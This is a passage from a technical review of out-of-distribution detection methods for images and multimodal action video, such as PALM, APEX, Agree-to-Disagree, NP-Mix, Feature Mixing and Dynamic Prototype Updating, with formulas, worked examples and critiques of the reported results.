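DINOv2's own features are varied, but they worked poorly for detecting new classes from the same source as the known ones. Their FPR95 was 81.2% on those classes, compared with 1.1% on images from other sources. Rich features easily separate a tissue sample from a street scene, but not necessarily a known tissue type from a new one.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, leave the network alone and change the score. Their method, D-KNN, divides the normalised features into a principal part and a residual part, much as ViM does. It measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example separately in each part, and then standardises and combines the two distances. Here a higher value means more likely unknown:

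D(x) = a·(d_p − m_p)/σ_p + (1 − a)·(d_r − m_r)/σ_r.

The subscripts p and r stand for the principal and residual parts, m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between training examples, and a is a weight.

Suppose a typical known clip has a principal distance of 0.50 and a residual distance of 0.02, and the residual distance has a standard deviation of 0.005 across known clips. An unknown clip has the same principal distance but a residual distance of 0.05. Combining the two distances hardly separates the clips, because √(0.50² + 0.05²) is 0.502 for the unknown clip and the equivalent for the known clip is 0.500. Standardising the residual distance separately puts the unknown clip six standard deviations above the known average.

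With CIFAR-100 as the known data, D-KNN lowered the average FPR95 of k-nearest neighbours from 36.8% to 26.7%. The largest gains were on very simple images, such as handwritten digits, where FPR95 fell from 31.3% to 2.3%. However, the energy score's FPR95 on those digits was already close to zero with the same network. On ImageNet, the average improved only from 57.1% to 54.6%, and two of the seven sets of unknowns became harder to detect. FPR95 rose from 64.9% to 74.5% on ImageNet-O, a set chosen to be difficult.

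Peng and colleagues prove that the error of a standardised score like D-KNN's approaches zero as the classes collapse. Their proof assumes that the gap between known and unknown distances stays above some fixed size while the spread of the known distances approaches zero. If, as Yang and colleagues argue, training suppresses the same directions for unknown inputs as for known ones, that gap shrinks too and the guarantee no longer holds.

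### Several prototypes per class

Splitting suits a class such as running if its clips form separate groups, for example treadmills and tracks. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced PALM, which gives every class six prototypes. A small extra network projects each feature onto a sphere of radius one, where training uses the loss

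L = −log [ Σ_k w_k^y exp(p_k^y·z/τ) / Σ_c Σ_k w_k^c exp(p_k^c·z/τ) ].

Here z is the projected feature, p_k^c is the k-th prototype of class c, and the weights w measure how strongly the input belongs to each prototype. Training can lower this loss for a treadmill clip by moving its feature close to a treadmill prototype, without moving it close to every other running clip.

PALM computes the weights for each batch from the similarities between features and prototypes, with a correction that spreads the inputs over all the prototypes. It keeps the five largest weights for each input and sets the sixth to zero. Each prototype then moves slightly towards the features assigned to it:

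p_k^c ← normalise(0.999·p_k^c + 0.001·Σ w_k^c z).

The prototypes stop moving when training ends, unlike those in methods that update prototypes during use.

A second loss pulls the prototypes of one class towards each other and pushes those of different classes apart. PALM therefore compresses each class at two levels, since inputs group tightly around each prototype and the groups of a class lie near each other. The split is also fairly soft, because an input can belong to five of the six prototypes at once.

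On CIFAR-100 with five sets of unknown images, PALM had an average FPR95 of 28.0%, compared with 40.9% for CIDER, a similar method with one prototype per class. Part of that difference comes from the score, but most of it remained when both methods used k-nearest neighbours, with PALM at 30.2%. PALM also did worse when Lu and colleagues reduced it to one prototype per class.

### Choosing the number of prototypes

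An apple probably needs fewer prototypes than a scene with many forms. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, chose a number for each class in a method called APEX. They follow the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. In practice they use a standard approximation, the Bayesian information criterion:

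K_c = argmin_k [ N(k)·ln n_c − 2 ln L_c(k) ].

Before training starts, the method fits a mixture of k Gaussians to the DINOv2 features of the n_c images in class c. L_c(k) is the likelihood of the best fit, and N(k) is its number of parameters. Adding a Gaussian always improves the fit, so the first term penalizes the extra parameters.

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so ln n_c is about 6.2. If a feature has 384 entries and each cloud needs a mean and a variance for every entry, plus one weight, another cloud adds 769 parameters. That cloud is then worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood by about 2,390, or 4.8 per image.

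APEX trains with the same two losses as PALM and then rates each prototype on two qualities. Cohesion is the average cosine similarity between the prototype and the inputs assigned to it. Separation is one minus its similarity to the nearest prototype of another class. The sum of the two is the quality Q_k, and the confidence of a class combines the qualities of its prototypes:

Conf(c) = τ log Σ_k exp(Q_k/τ).

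The final score is the Mahalanobis distance with an adjustment for confidence:

S(x) = −min_c [ (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) / (1 + α·Conf(c)) ].

The sum makes confidence depend on the number of prototypes as well as their quality. If a class has K prototypes of equal quality Q, Conf(c) is Q + τ log K. With τ = 1, α = 0.5 and Q = 1.2, APEX divides the distance by 1.6 for a class with one prototype and by about 2.3 for a class with four. A class with more prototypes therefore has a wider acceptance region, much as if it had its own, looser threshold.

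The score still uses one mean μ_c per class and one shared covariance, computed from the encoder's features instead of the projected ones. An unknown that falls between two groups of a class can therefore still score as a clear member of that class. The prototypes help only if training brings the groups close enough for one mean to describe them.

Peng and colleagues tested APEX on CIFAR-100 with the same network and the same five sets of unknowns as PALM.

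| Method | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PALM, as Lu and colleagues reported it | 28.0% | 93.8% |
| PALM, as Peng and colleagues reran it | 33.4% | 92.5% |
| The chosen numbers, shuffled between classes | 30.8% | 92.4% |
| APEX without the confidence adjustment | 30.1% | 92.6% |
| APEX | 29.3% | 92.9% |

APEX beats the rerun of PALM but not PALM's original result, so its advantage on this benchmark is uncertain. Peng and colleagues consider it essential to give each class the right number of prototypes, but the evidence for this is weak. Shuffling the numbers among classes raised FPR95 by only 0.7 points, while the reported variation between runs of APEX is about 1.3 points.

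They also argue that using a fixed number of prototypes causes collisions, in which prototypes of different classes end up in almost the same place. In their rerun of PALM, 55 of the 600 prototypes had a separation below 0.01, including some for leopard and tiger. APEX had none below that limit, but its smallest separation was 0.013, so some prototypes of different classes were still very close. The two methods' results were closer on 100 ImageNet classes, with an average FPR95 of 32.4% for APEX and 33.9% for PALM.

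### A surface in place of points

However many prototypes a class has, each is still a point. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*, give each class a small autoencoder instead. It compresses the feature z to fewer numbers and reconstructs it as A_c(z). The features it can reproduce well form a curved surface, and the reconstruction error measures the distance from z to that surface. Class probabilities come from these errors:

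p(c | z) = exp(−γ‖z − A_c(z)‖₁) / Σ_j exp(−γ‖z − A_j(z)‖₁).

This compresses a class in some directions and keeps its variety in others. If the surface for the running class includes changes of speed, fast and slow runners can have different features and both get small errors. Training still penalises features that lie off the surface.

Using absolute errors instead of squared ones removes the incentive to push clips past their own class prototype. In a one-dimensional example, the prototype for running is at 0 and the one for eating is at 1. With squared distances, the logarithm of the odds that a clip with feature z shows running is (z − 1)² − z² = 1 − 2z. This keeps growing as z moves below 0, so pushing running clips further past their prototype keeps lowering the loss. With absolute distances, the logarithm is |z − 1| − |z|, which equals 1 for every z below 0, so moving past the prototype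 doesn't lower the loss.

Unknown inputs often produced small features, which are easy to reconstruct, so their reconstruction error was low. Huang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the error by the squared size of the feature. With six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unknown, their method had an AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 82.8% for an earlier method with point prototypes. The final score also includes two measures of which feature entries each class activates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using a surface instead of a point.

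### Where the results conflict

Some of the disagreement over compression and variety arises because studies look at different layers. Harun and colleagues use both in the same network, and the loss that spreads the encoder's features also lowered the projector's FPR95 from 67.5% to 65.1%. PALM and APEX form compact groups in the projected features but compute their scores from the encoder. A finding that compact features help therefore applies to the layer and score used in that study.

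The datasets also differ. Harun and colleagues train on varied photographs, while most of Yang and colleagues' datasets come from a single kind of source. In a varied collection, background and style can help identify a class, which is some reason to keep them during training. Both results could be right if collapse helps on varied data and harms on data from a single kind of source.

Researchers still disagree about full collapse. Yang and colleagues call its geometry "catastrophic" for detection, while Harun and colleagues deliberately build that geometry into their projector. Both groups cite Haas, Yolland and Rabus, but Harun and colleagues cite the work as evidence that normalising features causes collapse and so improves detection, while Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that nearly collapsed features harm detection and that normalising them partly repairs the damage.

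Researchers disagree in a similar way about label smoothing. *Know Yourself Better* (2024) links more diverse object features to better open-set recognition on images, and credits label smoothing with making features less concentrated around prototypes. Harun and colleagues use label smoothing because earlier work found that it strengthens collapse. Measuring both within-class spread and detection error on the same networks, with and without smoothing, would help settle the disagreement.

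Cen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for video, since they measured both within-class variance and detection on action clips. *Towards Open-set Gesture Recognition via Feature Activation Enhancement and Orthogonal Prototype Learning* (2023) applies prototype learning to gestures. *Reconstructing Humpty Dumpty* (2023) applies a graph autoencoder to action recognition, partly because ordinary classifiers struggle to tell an unusual member of a known class from an unknown. DPU uses a contrastive loss on video and optical flow. The results for MahaVar, D-KNN, PALM, APEX and class-specific reconstruction come from still images. None of the experiments above tests compression, variety or splitting on sound.

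Splitting may be harder to apply to video because the classes are often small. HMDB51 has about 133 clips per class, so six prototypes would have about 22 clips each. With the same 769 parameters per cloud, the APEX criterion would require a second prototype to improve the log-likelihood by about 14 per clip, roughly three times the requirement for CIFAR-100. Many action classes would probably end up with a single prototype, however varied their clips are.

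## How does disagreement between modalities reveal an unknown?

Most of the training methods in the previous section treat an input as a single feature. The networks in MultiOOD have a separate feature and classifier for each modality. The video and flow classifiers learn from the same labels, so they will probably both label a running clip "running". Swimming is not one of those labels, so both classifiers will mislabel a swimming clip. The video classifier may choose "eating" because there are café tables beside the pool, while the flow classifier chooses "running" because the limbs move fast.

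Dong and colleagues measured this effect in the near-OOD test on HMDB51, using the L1 distance between the two predictions:

Σ_c |p_c(video) − p_c(flow)|.

The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 2 if the two classifiers give probability to entirely different classes. It averaged 0.63 for known clips and 1.42 for unknown ones. Half the distance is the share of probability that the classifiers assign differently, which averaged about 32% for known clips and 71% for unknown ones. Dong and colleagues call this modality prediction discrepancy. They suggest that when training has given no information about an action, each classifier's prediction depends on the characteristics of its own modality.

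They also found that the gap between the known and unknown averages tends to be larger on datasets where the energy score works better. This comparison covers only four datasets, which differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence that disagreement causes better detection.

The L1 distance measures how much the two classifiers conflict, not how uncertain they are. If both spread their probability evenly over all the classes, the distance is 0, however unfamiliar the clip. A weak classifier will also disagree with a strong one on known clips. Dong and colleagues use disagreement only during training, and Doorenbos and colleagues later showed that it is a weak score by itself at test time.

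### Agree-to-Disagree training

Unknown clips aren't available during training, so Agree-to-Disagree (A2D) trains the classifiers to disagree about the wrong classes of known clips. Cross-entropy pushes both classifiers towards the true class y as usual, and an additional term pushes them to distribute the remaining probability differently across the other classes.

For each training clip, A2D removes the true class from both predictions and computes the Hellinger distance between the values that remain:

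H = √( ½ Σ_{c≠y} (√p_c(video) − √p_c(flow))² ).

The training loss is L = L_cls − γH, where L_cls is the average cross-entropy of the video, flow and joint classifiers, and γ is 0.5. With three modalities, H is the average over the three pairs.

Suppose the clip shows running and the classes are running, skipping and eating. If the video classifier predicts (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the flow classifier predicts (0.60, 0.10, 0.30), removing the running class leaves (0.30, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.30). Each pair adds up to 0.4, so neither is a probability distribution. Dong and colleagues call these values "prediction probabilities" but do not describe rescaling them to add up to one. The table shows how much difference rescaling makes.

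| Video prediction | Flow prediction | H without rescaling | H with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.60, 0, 0.40 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.98, 0.02, 0 | 0.98, 0, 0.02 | 0.14 | 1 |

Without rescaling, H can't exceed √(1 − p) when both classifiers give the true class probability p. The classifiers can then earn a larger reward by becoming less sure of the right answer. If their remaining probabilities don't overlap at all, the part of the loss that depends on p is

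−(2/3) ln p − 0.5·√(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 8/9. The two separate classifiers would therefore aim for about 89% on the true class instead of 100%, an effect similar to label smoothing. With rescaling, this incentive disappears, because the reward depends only on how the classifiers divide what is left. Anyone reimplementing A2D from the formulas has to choose between two losses that behave quite differently on confident predictions.

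### From disagreement to the score

The detector computes its score from the joint classifier or the joined feature, and H involves neither, so A2D can help only by changing the extractors that all the classifiers share.

One possible mechanism is that conflicting evidence cancels out in the joint classifier. On known HMDB51 clips, Doorenbos and colleagues could predict the joint output almost exactly from weighted sums of the separate classifiers' logits (a correlation of 0.998). The relation is looser for unknown clips, but a simple average illustrates the idea. If video and flow both give the logits (6, 1, 0), their average has an energy score of 6.0 and a top probability of 99%. If flow gives (1, 6, 0) instead, the average is (3.5, 3.5, 0), the energy score falls to 4.2 and the top probability falls to 49%.

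Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because detection also improved when there was no second prediction to disagree with. Dong and colleagues trained a network on both video and flow, then withheld the flow at test time. The energy score from its video classifier had an FPR95 of about 53% on HMDB51, compared with 64% for a network trained on video alone. The training must have improved the video features themselves, though part of the gain may come from NP-Mix, the outlier method described below, which this network also used.

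Dong and colleagues also tried training tasks that bring modalities closer together. With ordinary training on both modalities, the energy score had an FPR95 of 43.4%. Making one modality imitate the other raised this to 53.8%, and matching the lengths of their features raised it to 55.6%. These results fit the idea that modalities should keep some independence. However, a contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together, lowered FPR95 to 39.7%, so bringing features together isn't always harmful.

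### Artificial outliers from neighbouring classes

NP-Mix, short for nearest neighbour prototype-based mixup, gives the network artificial unknowns to train on. For each class, it finds the two other classes with the nearest prototypes and picks one of them at random. It then takes a random clip from each of the two paired classes and mixes their joined features:

z̃ = λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂, with λ drawn from a Beta(10, 10) distribution.

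This distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.11, so most outliers are near the midpoint between the two clips. A mixture of a running clip and a skipping clip, for example, would be roughly half of each. The method splits the mixture back into a video part and a flow part and passes each to its own classifier. The loss is lower when the Hellinger distance between the two predictions is large and each prediction has high entropy. The method doesn't need to remove any class, because the mixture is supposed to belong to none of them.

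These two goals partly conflict. Entropy is highest when both classifiers spread their probability evenly over all the classes, but the distance between their predictions is then 0. With four classes, two flat predictions give a reward of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for entropy and 0 for distance. If video instead splits its probability evenly between two classes and flow splits its probability evenly between the other two, the total reward is ln 2 + 1 ≈ 1.69. Training therefore favours uncertain predictions that disagree with each other.

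The method assumes that the space between neighbouring classes contains no known clips. This assumption is less likely to hold when a class varies widely. If "running" has separate groups for treadmills and tracks, a point between a treadmill clip and a clip of someone skipping in a gym could be close to other running clips, and the network would learn to be unsure about those clips.

### New actions from the same dataset

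The table gives near-OOD results for the energy score on video and flow. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, A2D | FPR95, A2D and NP-Mix | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, A2D and NP-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 96.1 | 98.5 |
| HMDB51 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.4 | 87.5 | 88.9 |
| Kinetics-600 | 68.8 | 64.6 | 63.7 | 75.5 | 77.1 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 76.7 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 68.3 | 73.8 |

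A2D provides most of the improvement, and NP-Mix adds a small gain on three of the four datasets. The largest relative gain is on UCF101, which was already the easiest dataset. On Kinetics-600 and the kitchen clips, the detector still accepts about two thirds of the unknown clips.

Most of the other scores also improved, with some exceptions. On HMDB51, the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 40.3% with ordinary training to 44.9% with A2D, and was 41.6% with A2D and NP-Mix together, although its AUROC improved. For k-nearest neighbours on UCF101, A2D cut FPR95 from 15.6% to 7.5%, but adding NP-Mix raised it to 12.0%. On Kinetics-600, the AUROC for k-nearest neighbours fell slightly overall, from 74.6% to 74.2%.

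Differences of a few points may be due to chance. Doorenbos and colleagues retrained A2D with NP-Mix three times using the official code. On the kitchen clips, GEN averaged an FPR95 of 70.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, compared with 65.3% in the original paper and 76.9% with ordinary training. On HMDB51, it averaged 38.4%, against 36.0% in the original. The Kinetics result was slightly better than the published one. Dong and colleagues had themselves repeated the HMDB51 test with three random seeds and with five random divisions of the classes, and results still improved on average in both.

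The gains also appear with other networks. With a different pair of convolutional extractors on HMDB51, the energy score's FPR95 fell from 50.8% to 36.6%. With transformers on kitchen video and sound, it fell from 83.4% to 69.8%. In the transformer test, however, classification accuracy with ASH fell from 52.6% to 14.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four classes.

### Which distance and which outliers?

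Dong and colleagues tested other distances and other outlier methods on HMDB51 with four scores (energy, GEN, k-nearest neighbours and ViM). Averaged over these scores, FPR95 was 41.7% with ordinary training, 35.2% with the Hellinger distance, 36.2% with both L1 and Wasserstein, and 37.4% with L2. The choice of distance therefore matters little, and L1 had a better AUROC than Hellinger with three of the four scores.

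The choice of outliers matters more. Mixup blends random clips from any classes, while VOS and NPOS create outliers close to the known data. The averages below cover the same four scores.

| Training | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.7% | 87.9% |
| A2D without outliers | 36.2% | 89.1% |
| A2D with NPOS | 41.4% | 88.2% |
| A2D with Mixup | 39.5% | 88.5% |
| A2D with VOS | 37.3% | 88.7% |
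| A2D with NP-Mix | 35.2% | 89.4% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that every outlier method improves detection, and on average each does better than ordinary training. But three of the four do worse than A2D alone, and NP-Mix does only one point better. On this dataset, most of the benefit comes from training the modalities to disagree, and badly chosen outliers can cancel nearly all of that benefit.

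### Unknowns from other datasets, and sound

For far unknowns, the published results combine A2D and NP-Mix, so they don't show what each contributes. With HMDB51 as the known data, training with both lowered the average FPR95 from 29.7% to 22.7% for energy, from 42.0% to 24.0% for ASH and from 16.7% to 11.8% for ViM. ViM with ordinary training still beat energy with the new training, so switching the score from energy to ViM helped more than changing the training.

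With Kinetics-600 as the known data, FPR95 improved from 62.0% to 55.3% for energy and from 54.9% to 50.2% for GEN. Maximum softmax probability did not improve overall (58.4% before and 58.8% after). It did slightly better on three of the unknown datasets, but its FPR95 on kitchen clips rose from 43.4% to 52.8%.

Adding sound helped on only one of the two datasets. The figures below are the energy score's near-OOD FPR95 after training with both methods.

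| Modalities | EPIC-Kitchens | Kinetics-600 |
|---|---|---|
| Video and flow | 67.9% | 63.7% |
| Video and sound | 67.7% | 64.1% |
| Video, flow and sound | 62.7% | 63.8% |

Kitchen actions such as washing and cutting make distinctive sounds, which may be why a third modality helps there. Soundtracks from YouTube often contain music or speech unrelated to the action. Despite the gain on the kitchen clips, the new training slightly lowered classification accuracy there, from 73.1% to 71.5% with all three modalities.

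### Feature Mixing

Finding neighbouring classes takes time. *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaces this step with a random swap. Its method, Feature Mixing, takes the video and flow features of a known clip and exchanges N randomly chosen entries between them. If the video feature is (0.2, 1.5, 0.7) and the flow feature is (3.0, 0.1, 2.2), swapping the second video entry with the third flow entry gives (0.2, 2.2, 0.7) and (3.0, 0.1, 1.5). Training then maximises the entropy of the model's prediction for the swapped features.

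Each entry in a video feature normally has its own range and its own relation to the other entries, and the swap disrupts both. Liu and colleagues prove that swapped features lie further from the known mean, on average, than real ones. The proof assumes that feature entries are uncorrelated, and it doesn't show that real unknown clips fall in the same region as swapped features. They also prove that a swap moves a feature by at most √(2N)·δ, where δ is the largest difference between any video entry and any flow entry. They call this limit small, but with their setting of N = 512 it is 32δ, and the swap changes 1,024 of the 4,352 entries.

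These far-OOD results use the energy score and average over four unknown datasets.

| Training | HMDB51 known, FPR95 | HMDB51 known, AUROC | Kinetics-600 known, FPR95 | Kinetics-600 known, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.7% | 92.6% | 62.0% | 75.1% |
| NP-Mix | 22.7% | 93.9% | 55.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature Mixing | 20.0% | 94.2% | 54.8% | 79.2% |

Feature Mixing is slightly better than NP-Mix on average, but with HMDB51 as the known data, its FPR95 on kitchen clips was worse, at 10.2% compared with 7.0% for NP-Mix and 8.1% for ordinary training. Its average lead is also small relative to the variation between training runs. When Doorenbos and colleagues repeated the NP-Mix test on HMDB51, the standard deviation ranged from 2.7 to 5.7 points, depending on the unknown dataset.

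It is unclear how much of this result depends on disagreement. The NP-Mix figures come from the MultiOOD paper and include A2D. Liu and colleagues say they replaced only the outlier method in that framework, but the loss they give for Feature Mixing has no disagreement term. If they left A2D out, high entropy on artificial outliers was enough to match the results with A2D.

The advantage in speed is clearer. Creating 2,048 outliers took 0.058 seconds with Feature Mixing, 0.545 with NP-Mix and 152 with VOS. Speed matters most for segmentation, where every point in a scene needs its own prediction and Feature Mixing was about 370 times faster than NP-Mix. The method also works with three modalities, by passing entries around in a circle. On kitchen clips with video, flow and sound, it had an FPR95 of 61.4% and an accuracy of 73.7%, avoiding the loss of accuracy seen with NP-Mix. It also works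 on video alone, where swapping entries between the two halves of one feature lowered FPR95 on HMDB51 from 64.1% to 57.3%.

### The same pressure on every clip

A2D uses one value of γ for the whole training set, so a clip of a sprinter on a track, filmed from the side, gets the same weight on disagreement as a clip of a runner on a treadmill, filmed from behind. Li and colleagues object that clips near the centre of a class usually get consistent predictions from all modalities, and that forcing those predictions apart confuses the classifier.

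Their evidence is that classification accuracy fell after A2D and NP-Mix training, a drop they call significant. With HMDB51 as the known data in the far-OOD test, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.9%. The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 877 known clips, which would make the drop three clips. In the near-OOD tests with video and flow, accuracy mostly rose slightly.

Li and colleagues also compared four fixed strengths of the pressure, using the Mahalanobis distance. On UCF101, FPR95 was lowest (6.9%) at a strength of 0.3 and highest (10.2%) at 0.1. On Kinetics-600, it was lowest at 0.1, but all four results were between 92.5% and 93.6%, so the detector was nearly useless at every strength tested. This suggests that the best strength may depend on the dataset, but the comparison didn't test whether typical and unusual clips of one class need different strengths.

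The objection is still reasonable for varied classes. A fixed γ has to suit both the sprinter and the treadmill runner, and the loss doesn't account for how typical a clip is. Dynamic Prototype Updating adjusts the pressure for each clip according to its similarity to its class prototype.

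## How does Dynamic Prototype Updating treat variable classes?

Dynamic Prototype Updating (DPU) changes how a network trains on varied classes. It pulls the clips of each class together and updates a prototype for the class during training. It then makes the predictions of the video and flow classifiers differ more for clips far from the prototype than for clips near it. Li and colleagues presented the method at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2025.

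Dynamic Prototype Updating changes the prototypes only during training, so the detector doesn't adapt to the clips it processes afterward. It accepts or rejects each clip using an ordinary score such as energy or ViM, without using the prototypes.

### Pulling a class together

The first step compares the clips in each training batch. For a running clip, the other running clips in the batch are positives and the clips of all other classes are negatives. If θ is the angle between two features from the same modality, the loss for one clip is

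L = −log [ A / (A + B) ],

where A is the sum of exp(cos(θ + m)/t) over the positives and B is the sum of exp(cos θ/t) over the negatives. Li and colleagues set the margin m to 10° and t to 0.05.

The margin adds 10° to the angle between a clip and each of its positives. Suppose a running clip has one positive at 40° and one negative at 50°. Without the margin, the positive contributes 92% of A + B and the loss is only 0.08. With the margin, the positive and negative contribute equally and the loss rises to 0.69, so training keeps pulling the running clips together.

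Dynamic Prototype Updating then penalises uneven losses within a class. The penalty is twice the variance of the losses of that class's clips in the batch. Three running clips with losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 have a mean loss of 0.2 and a variance of 0.047. Three clips with losses of 0.2 each have the same mean but no variance, so they incur no penalty. The idea comes from invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning features on which one classifier works equally well in several settings.

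This variance measures how much the loss differs between clips in a class, not how spread out their features are. If half the running clips show treadmills and half show tracks, each clip may be close to its own group and far from the other. All the clips then have about the same loss, so the variance is near zero despite the split. DPU can therefore detect a few odd clips in a class but may miss an even split, the case that a single mean describes worst.

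It is also unclear which part of the network this step trains. Li and colleagues say they froze all the parameters of the SlowFast extractor. If so, the contrastive loss could only change layers added after it, and the paper doesn't describe any.

### Moving the prototypes

DPU keeps one prototype per class for each modality. For each batch, it computes H, the plain average of the class's features, and moves the prototype P according to

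P ← βP + (1 − β)·r·(H − P), with r = 1/(γ + V·N).

Here V is the variance of the losses, N is the number of clips of that class in the batch, β is 0.8, and γ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. When the losses within a class vary a lot, r is small and the batch changes the prototype less. This is meant to stop a batch with several odd clips from moving the prototype away from the centre of the class.

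The rule slows prototype updates for the whole class rather than targeting unusual clips. Li and colleagues describe the step as weighting clips by their similarity to the prototype, but the formula for H gives every clip the same weight. The factor N is also puzzling, because an average over more clips is usually more reliable, yet the rule gives it less influence.

### A problem in the printed rule

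An ordinary moving average settles at H if every batch has the same mean. The printed rule doesn't. Setting the new prototype equal to the old one gives (1 − β)P = (1 − β)·r·(H − P), so the prototype can only rest at

P = rH/(1 + r).

Each batch multiplies the distance from this resting point by β − (1 − β)r, which is 0.8 − 0.2r when β = 0.8. The prototype settles only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. When r exceeds 9, the factor is below −1 and the prototype overshoots by more with every batch.

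| V·N | r | Resting point | Effect of each batch on the distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20H | shrinks to 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50H | shrinks to 60% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.80H | falls to zero |
| 0.14 | 7.1 | 0.88H | overshoots, then shrinks to 63% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.98H | overshoots and grows 9.2-fold |

The fourth row corresponds to the three running clips with losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. If training narrows these losses to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, V·N falls to 0.02 and the prototype becomes unstable. The printed rule therefore fails when the contrastive step succeeds in evening out the losses.

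At the other extreme, a class with very uneven losses gets a prototype close to zero. High variance slows the prototype's updates, as Li and colleagues intend, but it also shrinks the prototype.

Small batches also cause a problem, because a class with only one clip in the batch has no variance, which makes r one million. DPU uses batches of 64 for most datasets, and the Kinetics near-OOD test has 129 known classes. If training batches are random and the classes are equally common, about 77% of the classes in a batch have only one clip in it.

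The formula may contain a misprint. Replacing βP with P would make the prototype rest at H, although it would still become unstable when r exceeds 10. The released code may well compute the update differently, so the formula alone isn't enough to show that the experiments had this problem. Good results wouldn't rule it out either, because a very large prototype would only push the next step's sigmoid to 0 or 1, and training could continue.

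### Less pressure near the prototype

The third step replaces the uniform pressure of Agree-to-Disagree (A2D) with a separate weight for each clip. DPU adds this term to the loss:

−μ·(1 − σ(F·P))·D.

F is the clip's video feature, P is the video prototype of its class, D is the Hellinger distance between the two classifiers' predictions, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) is the sigmoid function. The factor 1 − σ(F·P) is 0.12 when the similarity F·P is 2 and 0.5 when it is 0, so the push towards disagreement is about four times as strong for the less typical clip.

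The strength μ differs between datasets. Li and colleagues chose it with a grid search, and the table shows the resulting weights. In A2D, Dong and colleagues instead used 0.5 for every clip and dataset.

| Known data | μ | Weight at similarity 0 | Weight at similarity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| UCF101 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Kinetics-600 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 3.2 | 1.60 | 0.38 |

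DPU's weight still needs tuning for each dataset, and the largest is 16 times the smallest. The same weight also has less effect in DPU than in A2D, because DPU's printed loss adds the cross-entropies of the video, flow and joint classifiers, whereas A2D averages them. A weight of 0.50 in DPU is therefore comparable to about 0.17 in A2D. On every dataset except the kitchen clips, DPU may differ from A2D mainly in applying much less pressure overall.

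The effect of the sigmoid depends on the length of the feature vectors, which the paper doesn't specify. If both vectors have length one, the similarity lies between −1 and 1, and the factor only ranges from 0.73 to 0.27. If each vector has 2,000 entries of 0.1, the similarity is 20 and the factor is about two billionths, which removes almost all of the pressure. The method can only distinguish typical from unusual clips if the similarities fall in a moderate range.

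Shrinking prototypes would also change this factor. Suppose a clip's similarity to the batch mean H is 3. With r = 4, the prototype settles at 0.8H, so the clip's similarity to the prototype is 2.4 and the factor is 0.08. With r = 0.25, the prototype settles at 0.2H, so the similarity is 0.6 and the factor is 0.35. Under the printed rule, even typical clips of a class with uneven losses would get more pressure.

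The adjustment may also work in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues want to protect the agreement between modalities on typical clips and make the network more sensitive to unusual patterns. But the unusual clips in training still belong to known classes. If the adjustment is strongest for the rare treadmill runners, their video and flow predictions may conflict more, and similar clips could later score as unknown. Since the lowest-scoring known clips set the threshold for FPR95, this could hurt detection. None of the published results separate typical from unusual members of a class.

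Two details could also weaken the adjustment. The weight uses only the video feature, so a runner who looks typical but has unusual optical flow gets a low weight. A2D removes the true class before comparing the predictions, but DPU's formula uses the full predictions, so, taken literally, it also rewards disagreement about the true class.

### Outliers from mixed prototypes

The last step creates artificial unknowns. DPU joins the video and flow prototypes of a class end to end and mixes them with those of a nearby class:

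P̃ = ηP₁ + (1 − η)P₂.

The mixing weight η and the training on the mixtures follow NP-Mix, which mixes individual clips rather than prototypes. Mixing prototypes avoids outliers made from two odd clips, but the outliers are much less varied. With 25 classes and two neighbours for each, there are at most 50 ordered pairs of prototypes to mix, and the outliers for each pair lie near one line. For a varied class, that line may still pass through regions that contain members of the class.

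The full training loss is the sum of the classification loss, the disagreement term, 0.2 times the contrastive loss with its variance penalty, and 0.5 times the outlier loss. During the first two epochs, while the prototypes are forming, DPU uses a fixed disagreement weight instead of the adaptive one.

### The original results

DPU had a lower FPR95 than A2D with NP-Mix in 28 of 36 near-OOD comparisons (nine scores on each of four datasets) and a higher AUROC in 24. The table shows FPR95 percentages for three of the scores.

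| Dataset | Energy, A2D and NP-Mix | Energy, DPU | Mahalanobis, A2D and NP-Mix | Mahalanobis, DPU | ViM, A2D and NP-Mix | ViM, DPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 36.4 | 35.1 | 41.6 | 36.2 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| UCF101 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Kinetics-600 | 63.7 | 62.6 | 92.5 | 89.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 67.9 | 63.6 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 67.7 | 66.6 |

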